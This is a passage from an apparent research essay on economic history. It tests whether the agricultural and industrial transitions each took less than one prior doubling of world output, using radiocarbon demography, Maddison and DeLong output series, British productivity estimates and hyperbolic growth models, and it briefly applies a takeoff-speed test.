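All eight ratios are below one, as Hanson's claim requires. The choice of doubling time changes the ratio tenfold, while the choice of dates changes it less than fourfold. World output grew by about a third in the smallest case and sixfold in the largest, so it doubled fewer than three times even under the broadest definition.

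Even the longest transition would last more than one old doubling only if foragers doubled in less than 7,700 years, which means growing by more than 0.009% a year. The transition more easily exceeds one old doubling in Hanson's alternative account, in which growth accelerated over some 95,000 years. If foragers doubled every 22,000 years, that is 4.3 old doublings.

### Did farmers grow faster than foragers?

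The strongest challenge comes from *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016), which puts forager growth well above that threshold. The study estimated population growth from the ages of archaeological remains. A larger population leaves more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of radiocarbon dates from each century should rise and fall with the number of people.

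They used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Each date is a spread of probability over many calendar years, and they added the spreads together into one curve. Older material is more likely to have decayed or eroded away, so they divided the curve by an estimate of how much survives from each period. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the result and took the line's slope as the growth rate.

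Between about 11,000 and 4000 BC, the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.041% a year, doubling every 1,700 years and rising 18-fold over the period. European populations that were farming, or taking it up, grew at about the same long-run rate, as did the population of Australia. Zahid and colleagues conclude that climate or human biology, rather than the way people got their food, set the pace of growth. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* reaches a similar result for the Near East and Europe between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with continuous exponential growth and no lasting upswing from farming.

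If both groups grew at 0.04%, the speed-up factor is one instead of 250, and there is no transition to measure. If farming later reached the 0.08% in Hanson's model, the factor is about two. A new mode that grows only twice as fast takes a long time to overtake the old one. With doubling times of 1,700 and 900 years and Hanson's CES power of 2.4, the growth rate takes about 5,000 years, or three old doublings, to go from 10% to 90% of the way from the old rate to the new one. The archaeological lengths of 3,000 and 7,700 years equal 1.8 and 4.5 old doublings. On these figures, Hanson's claim is false for farming, the transition where it otherwise looks strongest.

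However, 0.04% can't have been the normal rate for foragers throughout prehistory. If it had been, a population of 4 million in 10,000 BC would have been only 10,000 in about 25,000 BC, when humans had already lived in Europe, Asia and Australia for tens of thousands of years. Earlier growth must have been slower on average, or interrupted by large declines. Zahid and colleagues think the population probably fell during the coldest part of the last ice age.

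Perhaps growth sped up for both foragers and farmers around the end of the ice age. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that the climate became warmer, wetter and much steadier after about 9700 BC, and that both groups were slowly turning to diets with more plants. In that case, the change could still have been short compared with the doubling time of ice-age foragers, but farming would not have caused it. But growth in Wyoming and Colorado was already at the new rate by 11,000 BC, before the climate settled. Some of that early growth may have come from people filling a continent they had recently reached.

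### How far to trust the radiocarbon rates

Zahid and colleagues also checked their result against published estimates of world population, which gave a similar growth rate of 0.043% a year, plus or minus 0.011 percentage points, between about 10,000 BC and the start of the Christian era. But this check can't distinguish steady growth from a sharp transition in the middle. Hanson's CES curve has such a transition, with almost no growth until about 6000 BC and then a rate approaching 0.08% a year, and its average over the same period is 0.037%, which is within the error.

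The two accounts differ most around 5000 BC. Starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BC, Hanson's curve reaches 5.4 million by 4856 BC, whereas steady growth of 0.04% reaches 31 million. Most published estimates are much closer to Hanson's number, but the outlier that De Long noted for about 5000 BC, eight times the others, would suit steady growth. A count of estimates can't settle the matter, because the prehistoric parts of such series are usually assumptions, as Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) point out in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*

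The growth estimated from the radiocarbon curves depends heavily on the correction for lost material. Without it, the rate for Wyoming and Colorado is 0.053% instead of 0.041%, and the population grows 41-fold instead of 18-fold. Zahid and colleagues also gave every date equal weight, so a site that archaeologists dated fifty times counts for more than one they dated twice. *A model of long-term population growth*, a study of central western Argentina, reduces this problem by grouping the dates from each site.

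A more serious problem for the comparison is that a date from a village counts the same as a date from a small camp. If farming made settlements larger as well as more numerous, the number of dates could rise much more slowly than the number of people. The growth in settlement size in northern China suggests this bias could be substantial. Such a bias would hide the difference that Hanson's account predicts.

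Evidence from skeletons does show faster growth after farming. In a growing population, a larger share of people are young, so a cemetery contains a larger share of immature skeletons. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) found signs that growth increased after farming was introduced, both in European cemeteries and in radiocarbon dates. The two kinds of evidence were significantly correlated.

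These results conflict less than they seem to with the equal long-run rates, because the faster growth often did not last. *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe* (Shennan, Downey and colleagues, 2013) found that regional populations rose after farming arrived and then fell. Zahid and colleagues took their European rate from this study. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* dates the start of growth to about 6150 BC and the peak to about 5550 BC, followed by a decline of roughly a thousand years. A line fitted over several thousand years averages the rise and the fall together. For the same reason, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* warns that rates from its short window are not directly comparable with those from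 other studies. It finds a marked shift in growth in Kyushu, Japan, about a century after rice farming began there.

Farming may therefore have raised the long-run growth rate only late, once crops had improved and villages could keep growing without collapse. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* similarly argues that farming's potential for explosive growth is hard to detect before the middle of the Holocene, the warm period since the last ice age. The radiocarbon comparison mostly ends around 4000 BC, so it can't rule out a late increase. In northern China, much of the rise in population came after that date.

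### Averages over boom and collapse

Modern records show forager populations growing far faster than the long-run rate of 0.04%. Tallavaara and Jørgensen list five such groups that grew by 0.26 to 2% a year. Sixteenth- to eighteenth-century tax records of the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland show periods of 1 to 3% growth separated by sharp declines, some due to war and others probably to a shortage of game.

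Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon dates would reveal such swings. They drew 5,000 dates from a simulated forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, then processed them in the usual way. The resulting curve missed the swings and followed only the average population, which depended on how much food the environment could provide. They argue that long-run radiocarbon rates measure changes in this average and reveal little about actual births and deaths. This is a good reason not to calculate family sizes from these rates, but a weaker objection to comparing them with Hanson's foraging rate, which is also an average over a very long time.

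But any such average is the small difference between large gains and large losses. In *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, Gurven and Davison (2019) studied ten small-scale societies, half of them hunter-gatherers, that grew by 1.6% a year on average. Even at 1%, a group of 100 people would grow to 7.5 billion in under 2,000 years. Gurven and Davison conclude that the most realistic explanation for humanity's slow growth combines somewhat higher mortality or lower fertility with repeated catastrophes.

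Suppose a population grows at 1% a year for 90 years, loses part of its members over the next ten, and repeats this every century. Its long-run doubling time depends on tiny differences in the size of the loss:

| Share of the population lost each century | Long-run doubling time |
|---|---|
| 57.5% | about 1,700 years |
| 59.0% | about 18,000 years |
| 59.15% | about 260,000 years |

If the loss is 59.2%, the population shrinks. Changing the severity of the crashes by less than two percentage points is therefore enough to move the growth rate from the radiocarbon rate to Hanson's. Small changes in births have a similar effect. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, with the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, 4.11 births per woman produce growth of 0.04% a year, and 4.15 produce 0.08%. No archaeological method can measure births or deaths that precisely.

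Even a perfectly measured average would be a poor guide to the pace of change that foragers were used to. In the example, the population doubles in 70 years during each boom and then loses more than half its members within a decade, whatever its long-run doubling time. A ratio of 0.01 means that farming raised the trend quickly compared with the trend's earlier slow pace, but foragers may still have seen a lot of change during those 230,000 years. At a boom's pace of one doubling every 70 years, a 3,000-year transition lasted 43 doublings.

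## How many doublings did the change from farming to industry take?

The change to industry is recent enough for economic historians to estimate world output century by century, and British output back to 1270. Even with these better data, the answers differ. With the dates from Hanson's sum of exponentials, the change took a fifth of the time that world output had previously needed to double. With figures for Britain that Christiano and Erdil discussed, it took more than one and a half times the old doubling time.

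### World output since 1500

Most long-run figures for world output derive from the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. The doubling times in this table are calculated from the totals in his *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). Those totals are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries. Each doubling time covers the period since the previous date, and the first row covers 1000 to 1500.

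| Year | World output (billions) | Doubling time of output | Output per person | Doubling time of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | $248 | 460 years | $566 | 1,330 years |
| 1600 | $331 | 240 years | $595 | 1,400 years |
| 1700 | $371 | 600 years | $615 | 2,100 years |
| 1820 | $695 | 130 years | $667 | 1,000 years |
| 1870 | $1,113 | 74 years | $875 | 130 years |
| 1913 | $2,732 | 33 years | $1,525 | 54 years |
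| 1950 | $5,330 | 38 years | $2,111 | 79 years |
| 1973 | $16,024 | 14 years | $4,091 | 24 years |
| 2001 | $37,194 | 23 years | $6,049 | 50 years |

Growth in total output had begun to speed up by the eighteenth century, while growth in output per person barely changed until 1820. Much of the difference comes from China. In Maddison's figures, China's population fell from 160 million to 138 million in the seventeenth century and then rose to 381 million by 1820, with output per person fixed at $600. China therefore accounts for 45% of the growth in world output between 1700 and 1820, and Britain for only 8%. Without China, world output doubled every 340 years in the seventeenth century, every 170 years from 1700 to 1820 and every 51 years from 1820 to 1870. Almost half of the growth that seems to mark the start of the industrial transition was therefore population growth in a farming economy.

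The early figures are much less reliable than the later ones. Maddison warns that estimates for the centuries before 1820 contain more conjecture, and the constant $600 for China is an example. According to DeLong, Maddison preferred to assume that output per person did not grow in Asia and Africa between 1500 and 1820 and grew by 0.2% a year in Western Europe. That assumption makes 1820 look like a sharper break than it may have been. DeLong instead inferred early output per person from the rate of population growth. In his series without the adjustment for new goods, output per person doubled about every 600 years between 1500 and 1800, more than twice as fast as in Maddison's.

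Newer work has not replaced these world totals. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2025) presents the current version of the Maddison Project Database, which continues Maddison's work. But for the world before 1820, Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) still uses growth rates from Maddison's original database. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that the update adds pre-industrial estimates for 13 countries. These estimates show growth in some places before 1820, but the world economy accelerated only afterwards. From 1820 to 2020, output per person rose almost 14-fold, or 3.8 doublings.

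DeLong's series is not an independent check on Maddison's. Both rely heavily on the population estimates that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, and DeLong takes his figures for output per person after 1820 from Maddison. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes these two series as the only attempts to estimate long-run world output that come close to best practice.

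### The world's old-doubling ratio

One set of dates comes from Hanson's four-term curve, where the unnamed 58-year term becomes the largest in 1730 and the industry term overtakes it in 1903. The interval is 173 years, or 0.20 of the curve's 860-year doubling time for farming. But both dates are crossover points, so growth was already changing before 1730 and kept rising after 1903.

A later start date would be 1820, when output per person began to grow faster. An earlier one would be 1700, or even 1500 if the transition includes the first signs of faster growth in Europe. A reasonable end date is 1950, because growth then jumped from 1.8% to 4.9% a year and has mostly stayed at 3% or more since.

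The old doubling time is also uncertain. DeLong's series gives 900 years for AD 1 to 1500, close to both of Hanson's fitted values, while Maddison's gives about 1,180. Shorter periods vary much more. In Maddison's figures, the doubling time is 5,400 years for the first millennium and about 460 years for 1000 to 1500. The next table uses old doubling times of 500, 900 and 2,000 years. Its output doublings come from Maddison's totals and assume steady growth between his dates.

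| Start and end | Length | Ratio if farmers doubled every 500 years | Every 900 years | Every 2,000 years | Output doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1950 | 130 years | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 2.9 |
| 1730–1903 | 173 years | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| 1700–1950 | 250 years | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 3.8 |
| 1500–1950 | 450 years | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 4.4 |

All twelve ratios are below one. The longest transition, which is close in length to the 430 years of Hanson's CES curve, has a ratio near one if the farming economy doubled every 500 years. If it doubled every 460 years, as in Maddison's figures for 1000 to 1500, the ratio would be 0.98. The 173-year transition would exceed one old doubling only if the farming economy had grown by more than 0.4% a year, and in Maddison's figures the world never sustained that rate for a century before 1700.

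The number of output doublings depends on how one values new products. Hanson gives 3.2 doublings for the unnamed term, and a direct count from 1730 to 1903 in the series he used gives 3.3. But that series includes DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods, which adds one doubling by 1900. Without that allowance, the count is 2.3, close to the 2.4 from Maddison's totals.

If the transition that began in 1700 ended in 1973 instead of 1950, the ratio would rise only from 0.28 to 0.30 at a 900-year doubling time. But the number of output doublings would rise from 3.8 to 5.4, because the world economy tripled between 1950 and 1973.

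From 1973 to 2001, the economy that followed the change to industry grew fast enough to double every 23 years. At that pace, Hanson's 173 years equal 7.5 doublings, and the 250 years from 1700 to 1950 equal 11.

### Christiano and Erdil on Britain

The industrial transition began in Britain, so Britain's record should show how quickly an economy changed without an example to copy. Stephen Broadberry and co-authors built the main series of British output estimates. The Maddison Project uses it for England from 1252 to 1700 and for the United Kingdom from 1700 to 1870, according to Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2024).

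In an online exchange with Erdil, Christiano cited estimates in which British output grew an average of 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. At 0.6% a year, output doubles in about 115 years. Christiano called this incredibly fast for a farming society, since others took more than 1,000 years to double their output, and asked whether Britain had already made its transition by 1476.

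Erdil answered that it definitely had not. He guessed that the transition started in the first half of the seventeenth century and ended around the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815. If it started in 1625, it lasted 190 years, or 1.65 doublings at Christiano's rate. A start in 1600 gives 1.9 doublings, and a start in 1650 gives 1.4. Britain's change therefore took longer than one doubling at the old growth rate for any start date in that range.

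Erdil had relied partly on a graph of British output per person, which turns upward in the middle of the seventeenth century. He then noticed that total output does not turn upward there, and acknowledged that the English Civil War might have distorted a smoother trend. By the end of the exchange, he was less sure of his view.

### What was Britain's old doubling time?

The 115-year figure is a poor measure of Britain's old growth rate. About half of the period from 1476 to 1781 falls inside the transition as Erdil dates it, so the "old" rate includes much of the transition's growth. The period also begins soon after the plagues of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries had halved England's population, so part of the growth that followed was recovery.

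Christiano anticipated the second objection and replied that growth was fast even when measured from the peak before the plague. As a rough check, growth of 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 adds up to 2.6 doublings. Population had halved since 1300 but wages had risen, so output in 1476 was probably more than half its earlier peak. Output therefore doubled between 1.6 and 2.6 times from 1300 to 1781, or once every 180 to 300 years. That is still much faster than the world average, but at this rate Erdil's 190 years equal between 0.6 and 1.0 of an old doubling.

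If the old growth rate is measured only over the years before the transition began, it is close to zero. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) plot English wages against population and find that both were almost the same in 1630 as in 1300. If people worked about as many days and labour's share of output was similar in both years, total output had hardly grown in more than three centuries.

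Maddison estimates that the population of what is now the United Kingdom was 0.8 million in AD 1 and 3.9 million in 1500, which implies a doubling every 650 years. Measuring to 1600 instead, after the population had recovered from the plague, gives a doubling every 540 years. If output per person changed little, total output doubled about as often. The figure for AD 1 can only be a rough guess, but the growth rate is close to the range for farming elsewhere.

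### When British productivity began to grow

Output can grow simply because there are more people, which is why many economic historians prefer to date the change by productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate it from wages and population. In a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less than the last, so wages fall when population rises. If wages hold up while population grows, productivity must have risen:

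log productivity = log wage + α × log population + constant

Here α measures how strongly population affects wages. The plague makes it possible to estimate α because it killed a large share of the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. If α were 0.5, for example, and the population doubled while wages stayed the same, productivity would have risen by 41%. For the industrial period, they also let the importance of land fall as coal and steam replaced energy from the land.

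"When Did Growth Begin?" finds no productivity growth in England between 1250 and 1590, growth of about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity would take about 350 years to double at 2% per decade and about 140 years at 5%. In 1850 it was 95% higher than in 1500, so it had not quite doubled. In Maddison's figures, total British output grew almost 13-fold, or 3.7 doublings, between 1500 and 1820.

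Several versions of the work date the start of productivity growth to 1600, but they differ on when it sped up. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) reprints an early abstract that puts growth at 4% per decade from 1600 to 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues' 2023 version puts it at 3% per decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. The final version returns the break to 1810. Depending on the version, productivity growth took 170 or 210 years after it began to reach its faster industrial pace.

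Gregory Clark, an economic historian at the University of California, Davis, describes a much quicker change. In *The Industrial Revolution* (2014), he writes that England's efficiency growth rose from near zero to near 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800. In a later chapter of the same name (2024), he puts this growth close to zero before 1800 and at typical modern rates by 1860, so the change took about 60 years.

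The disagreement is partly about data. In Clark's series, which he built from wages, rents and other payments, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that this fits badly with other evidence. One estimate is that farming productivity rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850, and Clark himself has called the earlier swings in his series inexplicable if they are real. The share of English workers in agriculture also started a long decline around 1600. In *Too Much Revolution* (2000), a chapter of course notes, Clark also mentions signs that England was leaving its medieval pattern between 1650 and 1750.

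The evidence therefore favours a start well before 1800. The newer estimates have weaknesses too, because they assume that wages reflect what an extra worker adds to output and use the daily pay of unskilled building workers. The choice of building workers is less of a concern because farm workers' and craftsmen's wages moved in much the same way.

Even if the data are right, the date when the transition started depends on how the start is defined. Growth of 2% per decade is 40% of the way from zero to the early industrial rate of 5% per decade, but only about 20% of the way to Clark's 1% a year, or about 10% per decade. With either target, the transition started in 1600 if the start is when growth has covered a tenth of the distance, but after 1800 if it is when growth has covered half.

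The next table applies these dates to total output. The last row ends in 1950 because Christiano also observed that British growth reached 3% a year only in the twentieth century. In Maddison's data, British growth was fastest from 1950 to 1973, at 2.9% a year.

| Dating of Britain's change | Length | Ratio if output had doubled every 115 years | Every 300 years | Every 650 years | Output doublings |
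|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 1800–1860 | 60 years | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Erdil, 1625–1815 | 190 years | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, 1600–1810 | 210 years | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Start of Erdil's period to peak growth, 1625–1950 | 325 years | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 5.6 |

The ratio exceeds one for the three longest datings when the denominator is 115 years, but only for the longest when it is 300 years. The 115 years include both the recovery from the plague and much of the transition, so the columns for 300 and 650 years are better guides. In those columns, the ratios for Erdil's dating and for Bouscasse and colleagues' dating are between 0.3 and 0.7. Britain's change probably took less time than one doubling at the old growth rate, but the margin is much smaller than for the change to farming.

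### Why the world and Britain give different answers

The ratio is 0.20 for the world using Hanson's dates and 1.65 for Britain using Erdil's, about eight times as high. The change took a similar time in both cases, 173 years for the world and 190 for Britain. Nearly all of the gap comes from the doubling times before the change, which were 860 years for the world and 115 for Britain.

Part of that difference comes from the periods measured. Hanson's doubling time of 860 years covers several millennia, while Christiano's 115 years covers three recent centuries. In Maddison's figures, world output doubled about every 240 years between 1500 and 1780. Using a recent period instead of the whole farming era thus multiplies the ratio by about 3.6, and using Britain instead of the world roughly doubles it again.

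The similar lengths are something of a coincidence, because world totals distort the timing in two opposite ways. First, they hide the transition's early start in England. Britain produced only 1.8% of world output in 1600, and its growth over the next hundred years added little more than 0.01 percentage points to the world's annual growth rate, which is too little to detect from world totals alone.

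World totals also make the change look longer than it was within each country, because industry took so long to spread. In Maddison's figures, output per person first grew by more than 1% a year in Britain and the United States between 1820 and 1870. Japan, Latin America and the former Soviet Union followed between 1870 and 1913. China, India and Africa, which had 45% of the world's people in 1950, did not grow that fast until the period from 1950 to 1973. If every country took Clark's 60 years to change, and the last group started 130 years after the first, the world as a whole would take 190 years.

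The other cause of the gap is the choice between total output and output per person. According to Our World in Data, England's total output grew between 1500 and 1650 only because its population grew, while income per person did not rise. After 1650, both grew. The doubling time just before the change is therefore fairly short for total output but has no finite value for income per person. Dividing the length of Erdil's transition by the doubling time for total output can give a ratio above one, while using income per person gives zero.

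Maddison's older figures would give a different result, because they show British output per person rising by 36% in the sixteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues describe Broadberry's series as showing slow but steady growth per person from 1270. This could be consistent with their own finding of no productivity growth before 1600. After the plague each survivor had more land, and later people may have worked more days a year. Both changes would raise output per person without any gain in productivity.

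For the world, the two units give less extreme results. Between 1500 and 1820, output per person grew at a rate that would double it in about 1,350 years in Maddison's data and 600 years in DeLong's. If the change lasted from 1820 to 1950, it took 0.10 of the old doubling time in Maddison's data or 0.21 in DeLong's. Over those 130 years, output per person doubled 1.7 times. Total output doubled 2.9 times, because population also grew about 2.4-fold.

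### Choosing a unit

Comparing the transitions to industry and to farming requires the world's total output. Population is the only measure of output for prehistory, so it has to be counted in both transitions. The old doubling time should also cover the whole farming era, as it does in Hanson's work, so that plagues and recoveries largely cancel out. On that basis, the industrial ratio is about 0.2 or 0.3, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

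The world ratio is a poor measure of how quickly life can change where a new kind of economy begins. The leading country's total output is more useful, provided that its old growth rate covers a full cycle of population loss and recovery. Britain's ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 is less precise than the world's, comes from a single case, and excludes later countries, which could copy existing machines and methods.

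Output per person is the obvious unit for living standards. But when income hardly grew before the change, the old-doubling ratio is close to zero even for a transition of several centuries, so it barely distinguishes short transitions from long ones. The doubling time after the change is a better basis for comparison. British output per person grew by 1.26% a year from 1820 to 1870, doubling every 55 years. Clark's 60 years were about one such doubling, and Erdil's 190 years were about three and a half.

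Productivity is the right measure for questions about causes, because it separates the effects of better methods from those of a larger population. The date when productivity began to grow can rule explanations in or out. If it began to grow around 1600, as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, the limits that Parliament placed on the Crown after 1688 came too late to have started the growth.

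## Were these changes breaks at all, or parts of one continuous acceleration?

Every ratio so far divides by an old doubling time, such as 230,000 years for foragers or 900 for farmers. But if growth had been speeding up all along, farming never had a normal doubling time to divide by, and choosing 900 years over 500 or 2,000 only reflects which centuries were averaged. Several researchers think world output did follow such a path, which they call hyperbolic growth.

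### Hyperbolic growth

When an exponentially growing economy doubles in size, it adds twice as much output each year as before, so its percentage growth stays the same. A hyperbolic economy adds more than twice as much:

dY/dt = cY^(1+b)

Here Y is output, t is time, c sets the overall pace and b measures how strongly the growth rate depends on output. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, cY^b. If b is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is positive, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^b.

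Integrating gives the time output needs to grow from Y to 2Y:

time to double = (1 − 2^(−b)) / (b × c × Y^b)

The next doubling starts from 2Y instead of Y, which makes the denominator 2^b times as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−b) times as long as the last.

AI Impacts estimates from De Long's series that each doubling of the world economy multiplied the yearly increase in output by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75. That puts b between 0.5 and 0.75, so each doubling takes 59 to 71% as long as the one before. If b is 0.5, a doubling that takes 900 years is followed by doublings of about 640, 450 and 320 years. If b is 0.75, the next three take about 540, 320 and 190 years.

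Intervals that keep shrinking by the same fraction add up to a finite total, so the equation reaches infinite output on a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues drew attention to this in 1960, when they fitted the equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Open Philanthropy, the date was evidently a joke, and population growth has fallen by half since peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968. Present-day supporters of the hyperbola think the equation described growth well until something interrupted it, and they don't expect infinite output.

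For growth to speed up 60-fold, the doubling time has to halve 5.9 times. If it halves b times for every doubling of output, this takes 5.9/b output doublings, or about 8 to 12 with AI Impacts' range for b. The curve is smooth throughout, so any start and end dates for a "transition" are arbitrary.

### Halvings per doubling

To compare the two views, we need a measure that doesn't assume either. One candidate is the number of times the doubling time halves while output doubles once. This number is zero within a growth mode, because the doubling time doesn't change, and it always equals b under hyperbolic growth. The number is very large if growth jumps to a higher rate almost instantly.

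Successive doublings give a simple way to calculate how many times the doubling time halves per doubling of output. If one doubling takes 400 years and the next takes 100, the doubling time has halved twice over one doubling of output. The table below applies this calculation to world output, counting back from 2019. It uses Roodman's output series, which he assembled mostly from published population estimates and Maddison's figures for income per person, without De Long's adjustment for new goods. The calculation assumes steady growth between the dates in the series.

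| Doubling | Years it took | Halvings since the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000–4700 BC | 60,000 | – |
| 4700–3380 BC | 1,320 | 5.5 |
| 3380–2390 BC | 990 | 0.4 |
| 2390–1330 BC | 1,060 | −0.1 |
| 1330–670 BC | 660 | 0.7 |
| 670–150 BC | 520 | 0.4 |
| 150 BC–AD 1060 | 1,200 | −1.2 |
| 1060–1520 | 460 | 1.4 |
| 1520–1770 | 250 | 0.9 |
| 1770–1870 | 100 | 1.3 |
| 1870–1904 | 33 | 1.6 |
| 1904–1936 | 32 | 0.1 |
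| 1936–1962 | 26 | 0.3 |
| 1962–1977 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 1977–2000 | 23 | −0.6 |
| 2000–2019 | 19 | 0.3 |

The measure is 5.5 for farming, far above anything AI Impacts' hyperbola would produce. The next five entries nearly cancel out, so the doubling that ended around 1060 took about as long as the one that ended in 3380 BC. The four entries after that are large, as the doubling time fell from 1,200 years to 33. It halved 5.2 times over four doublings of output, an average of 1.3 halvings per doubling. Since then the average has been below 0.2.

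These figures make farming look like a step and industry like a steep slope, but both depend on weak data. The 1,200-year doubling was unusually slow, and the average for the change to industry falls to 0.8, close to the top of AI Impacts' range, if we measure from the 520-year doubling before it. The farming figure relies on guesses about how many people were alive tens of thousands of years ago. If foragers everywhere doubled every 1,700 years, as radiocarbon dates suggest for Wyoming and Colorado, the entry of 5.5 would fall to about 0.4 and farming would no longer look like a step.

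### The four-to-one test

Christiano proposed a test of whether a future AI-driven takeoff is sudden, and AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies it to the past. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. More generally, the test requires a doubling in 4n years before the first doubling in n years, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

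An economy that jumped overnight from doubling every 900 years to doubling every 15 would count as fast on this test, because no 60-year doubling would come first. In a hyperbolic economy, a doubling that takes n years comes right after one that takes 2^b × n years, which is less than 4n whenever b is below 2. Hyperbolic growth with b below 2 therefore always counts as slow, however high the growth rate becomes. With a b of 0.5, for example, output doubles twice in the 3.4n years before the n-year doubling starts.

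AI Impacts checked the historical estimates, most of them De Long's, and found two exceptions, both in the early farming era:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000.

The second exception is less certain because there are few earlier estimates. AI Impacts reasons that output would have taken around 45,000 years to double at the pace it was growing by then.

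There was no exception for industry. The closest case came earlier, when output doubled between 1300 and 1600 after not doubling in the previous 1,200 years. But output had doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200, which is enough to count as slow. It had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was probably recovery.

Roodman's series gives the same result. An exception would be suggested if the time to double halved more than twice between one doubling and the next. The largest fall in the industrial era was 1.6 halvings, from 100 years to 33. Counting back from a different year changes individual entries but doesn't put any industrial doubling over the limit.

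### How industry can be both abrupt and gradual

Hanson's ratio compares the whole change with a typical doubling of the farming era, while the four-to-one test checks whether each fast doubling followed one that was only somewhat slower. The three doublings between 1520 and 1904 took 250, 100 and 33 years. Together they took about 0.43 times as long as a 900-year farming-era doubling, which is abrupt by Hanson's standard. But each took more than a quarter as long as the one before, so people had some warning that growth was speeding up.

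Some hyperbolic paths meet both standards exactly. If the last old doubling took T years, all the later ones together take

T / (2^b − 1)

years, even if they go on forever. This is less than T when b is above 1. For any b between 1 and 2, the whole acceleration fits inside one old doubling and still counts as slow on Christiano's test. The average of 1.3 for industry is in that range. With b between 0.5 and 0.75, however, the later doublings together take 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as the old one.

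Even so, a measured ratio below one doesn't rule out such a low b. Hanson's method averages the old doubling time over a long era but dates the transition to a shorter, later period. Suppose the world had followed a smooth hyperbola with a b of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047. Output would have doubled every 430 years on average between AD 1 and 1500. Hanson dates the transition to industry from 1730 to 1903, and those 173 years would give a ratio of 0.40, even though this imaginary economy never had any growth modes. The low ratio for industry is therefore compatible with both a break and a continuous acceleration, and we have to use the shape of the growth record to choose between them.

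### The case for a single curve

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of hyperbolic growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A larger population has more people who might invent something, and an invention can help everyone at once. In a Malthusian economy, better technology soon leads to more people, who then invent more. The population's growth rate therefore rises with its size.

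Kremer tested this with population estimates going back a million years, using the population at the start of each interval to predict its growth over that interval. Roodman reports estimates for b of 1.03 and 1.22 from two versions of the regression. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age, and found that the larger ones later developed more technology. This comparison is good evidence that size matters, but it doesn't show whether growth followed a smooth curve.

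Roodman fitted a hyperbola to output instead of population and added random shocks. In this model, an epidemic or a lucky invention changes output and therefore all later growth. His preferred estimate of b, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Other choices of data give values from 0.43 to 0.63. Most of the historical estimates fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047.

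The shocks greatly affect when growth takes off. In Open Philanthropy's account of the work, one of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC takes off by 3000 BC, while others have not taken off by AD 5000.

Open Philanthropy also plots output against the years remaining until 2047, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points since 10,000 BC lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it. But this kind of chart can hide large errors, because the end date comes from the same data as the line, and because growth at half or twice the expected speed is hard to see on an axis that covers a 46,000-fold increase in output. The next table compares average doubling times in Roodman's series with those of the smooth hyperbola described above.

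| Period | Doubling time in Roodman's series | Doubling time on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 7,100 years | 3,300 years |
| 4000 BC–AD 1 | 840 years | 1,400 years |
| AD 1–1500 | 830 years | 430 years |
| 1500–1820 | 220 years | 140 years |
| 1820–1913 | 49 years | 67 years |
| 1913–1970 | 25 years | 39 years |
| 1970–2019 | 20 years | 18 years |

The hyperbola fits well for such a simple curve. It gives 15.9 doublings since 10,000 BC, against 15.5 in the data, and its doubling times are mostly within a factor of two of the actual ones. But the errors are systematic. Growth more than triples on the hyperbola between the second and third periods, while in the data it hardly changes for 5,500 years. The doubling time in the data then falls 17-fold between the third and fifth periods, against about sixfold on the hyperbola.

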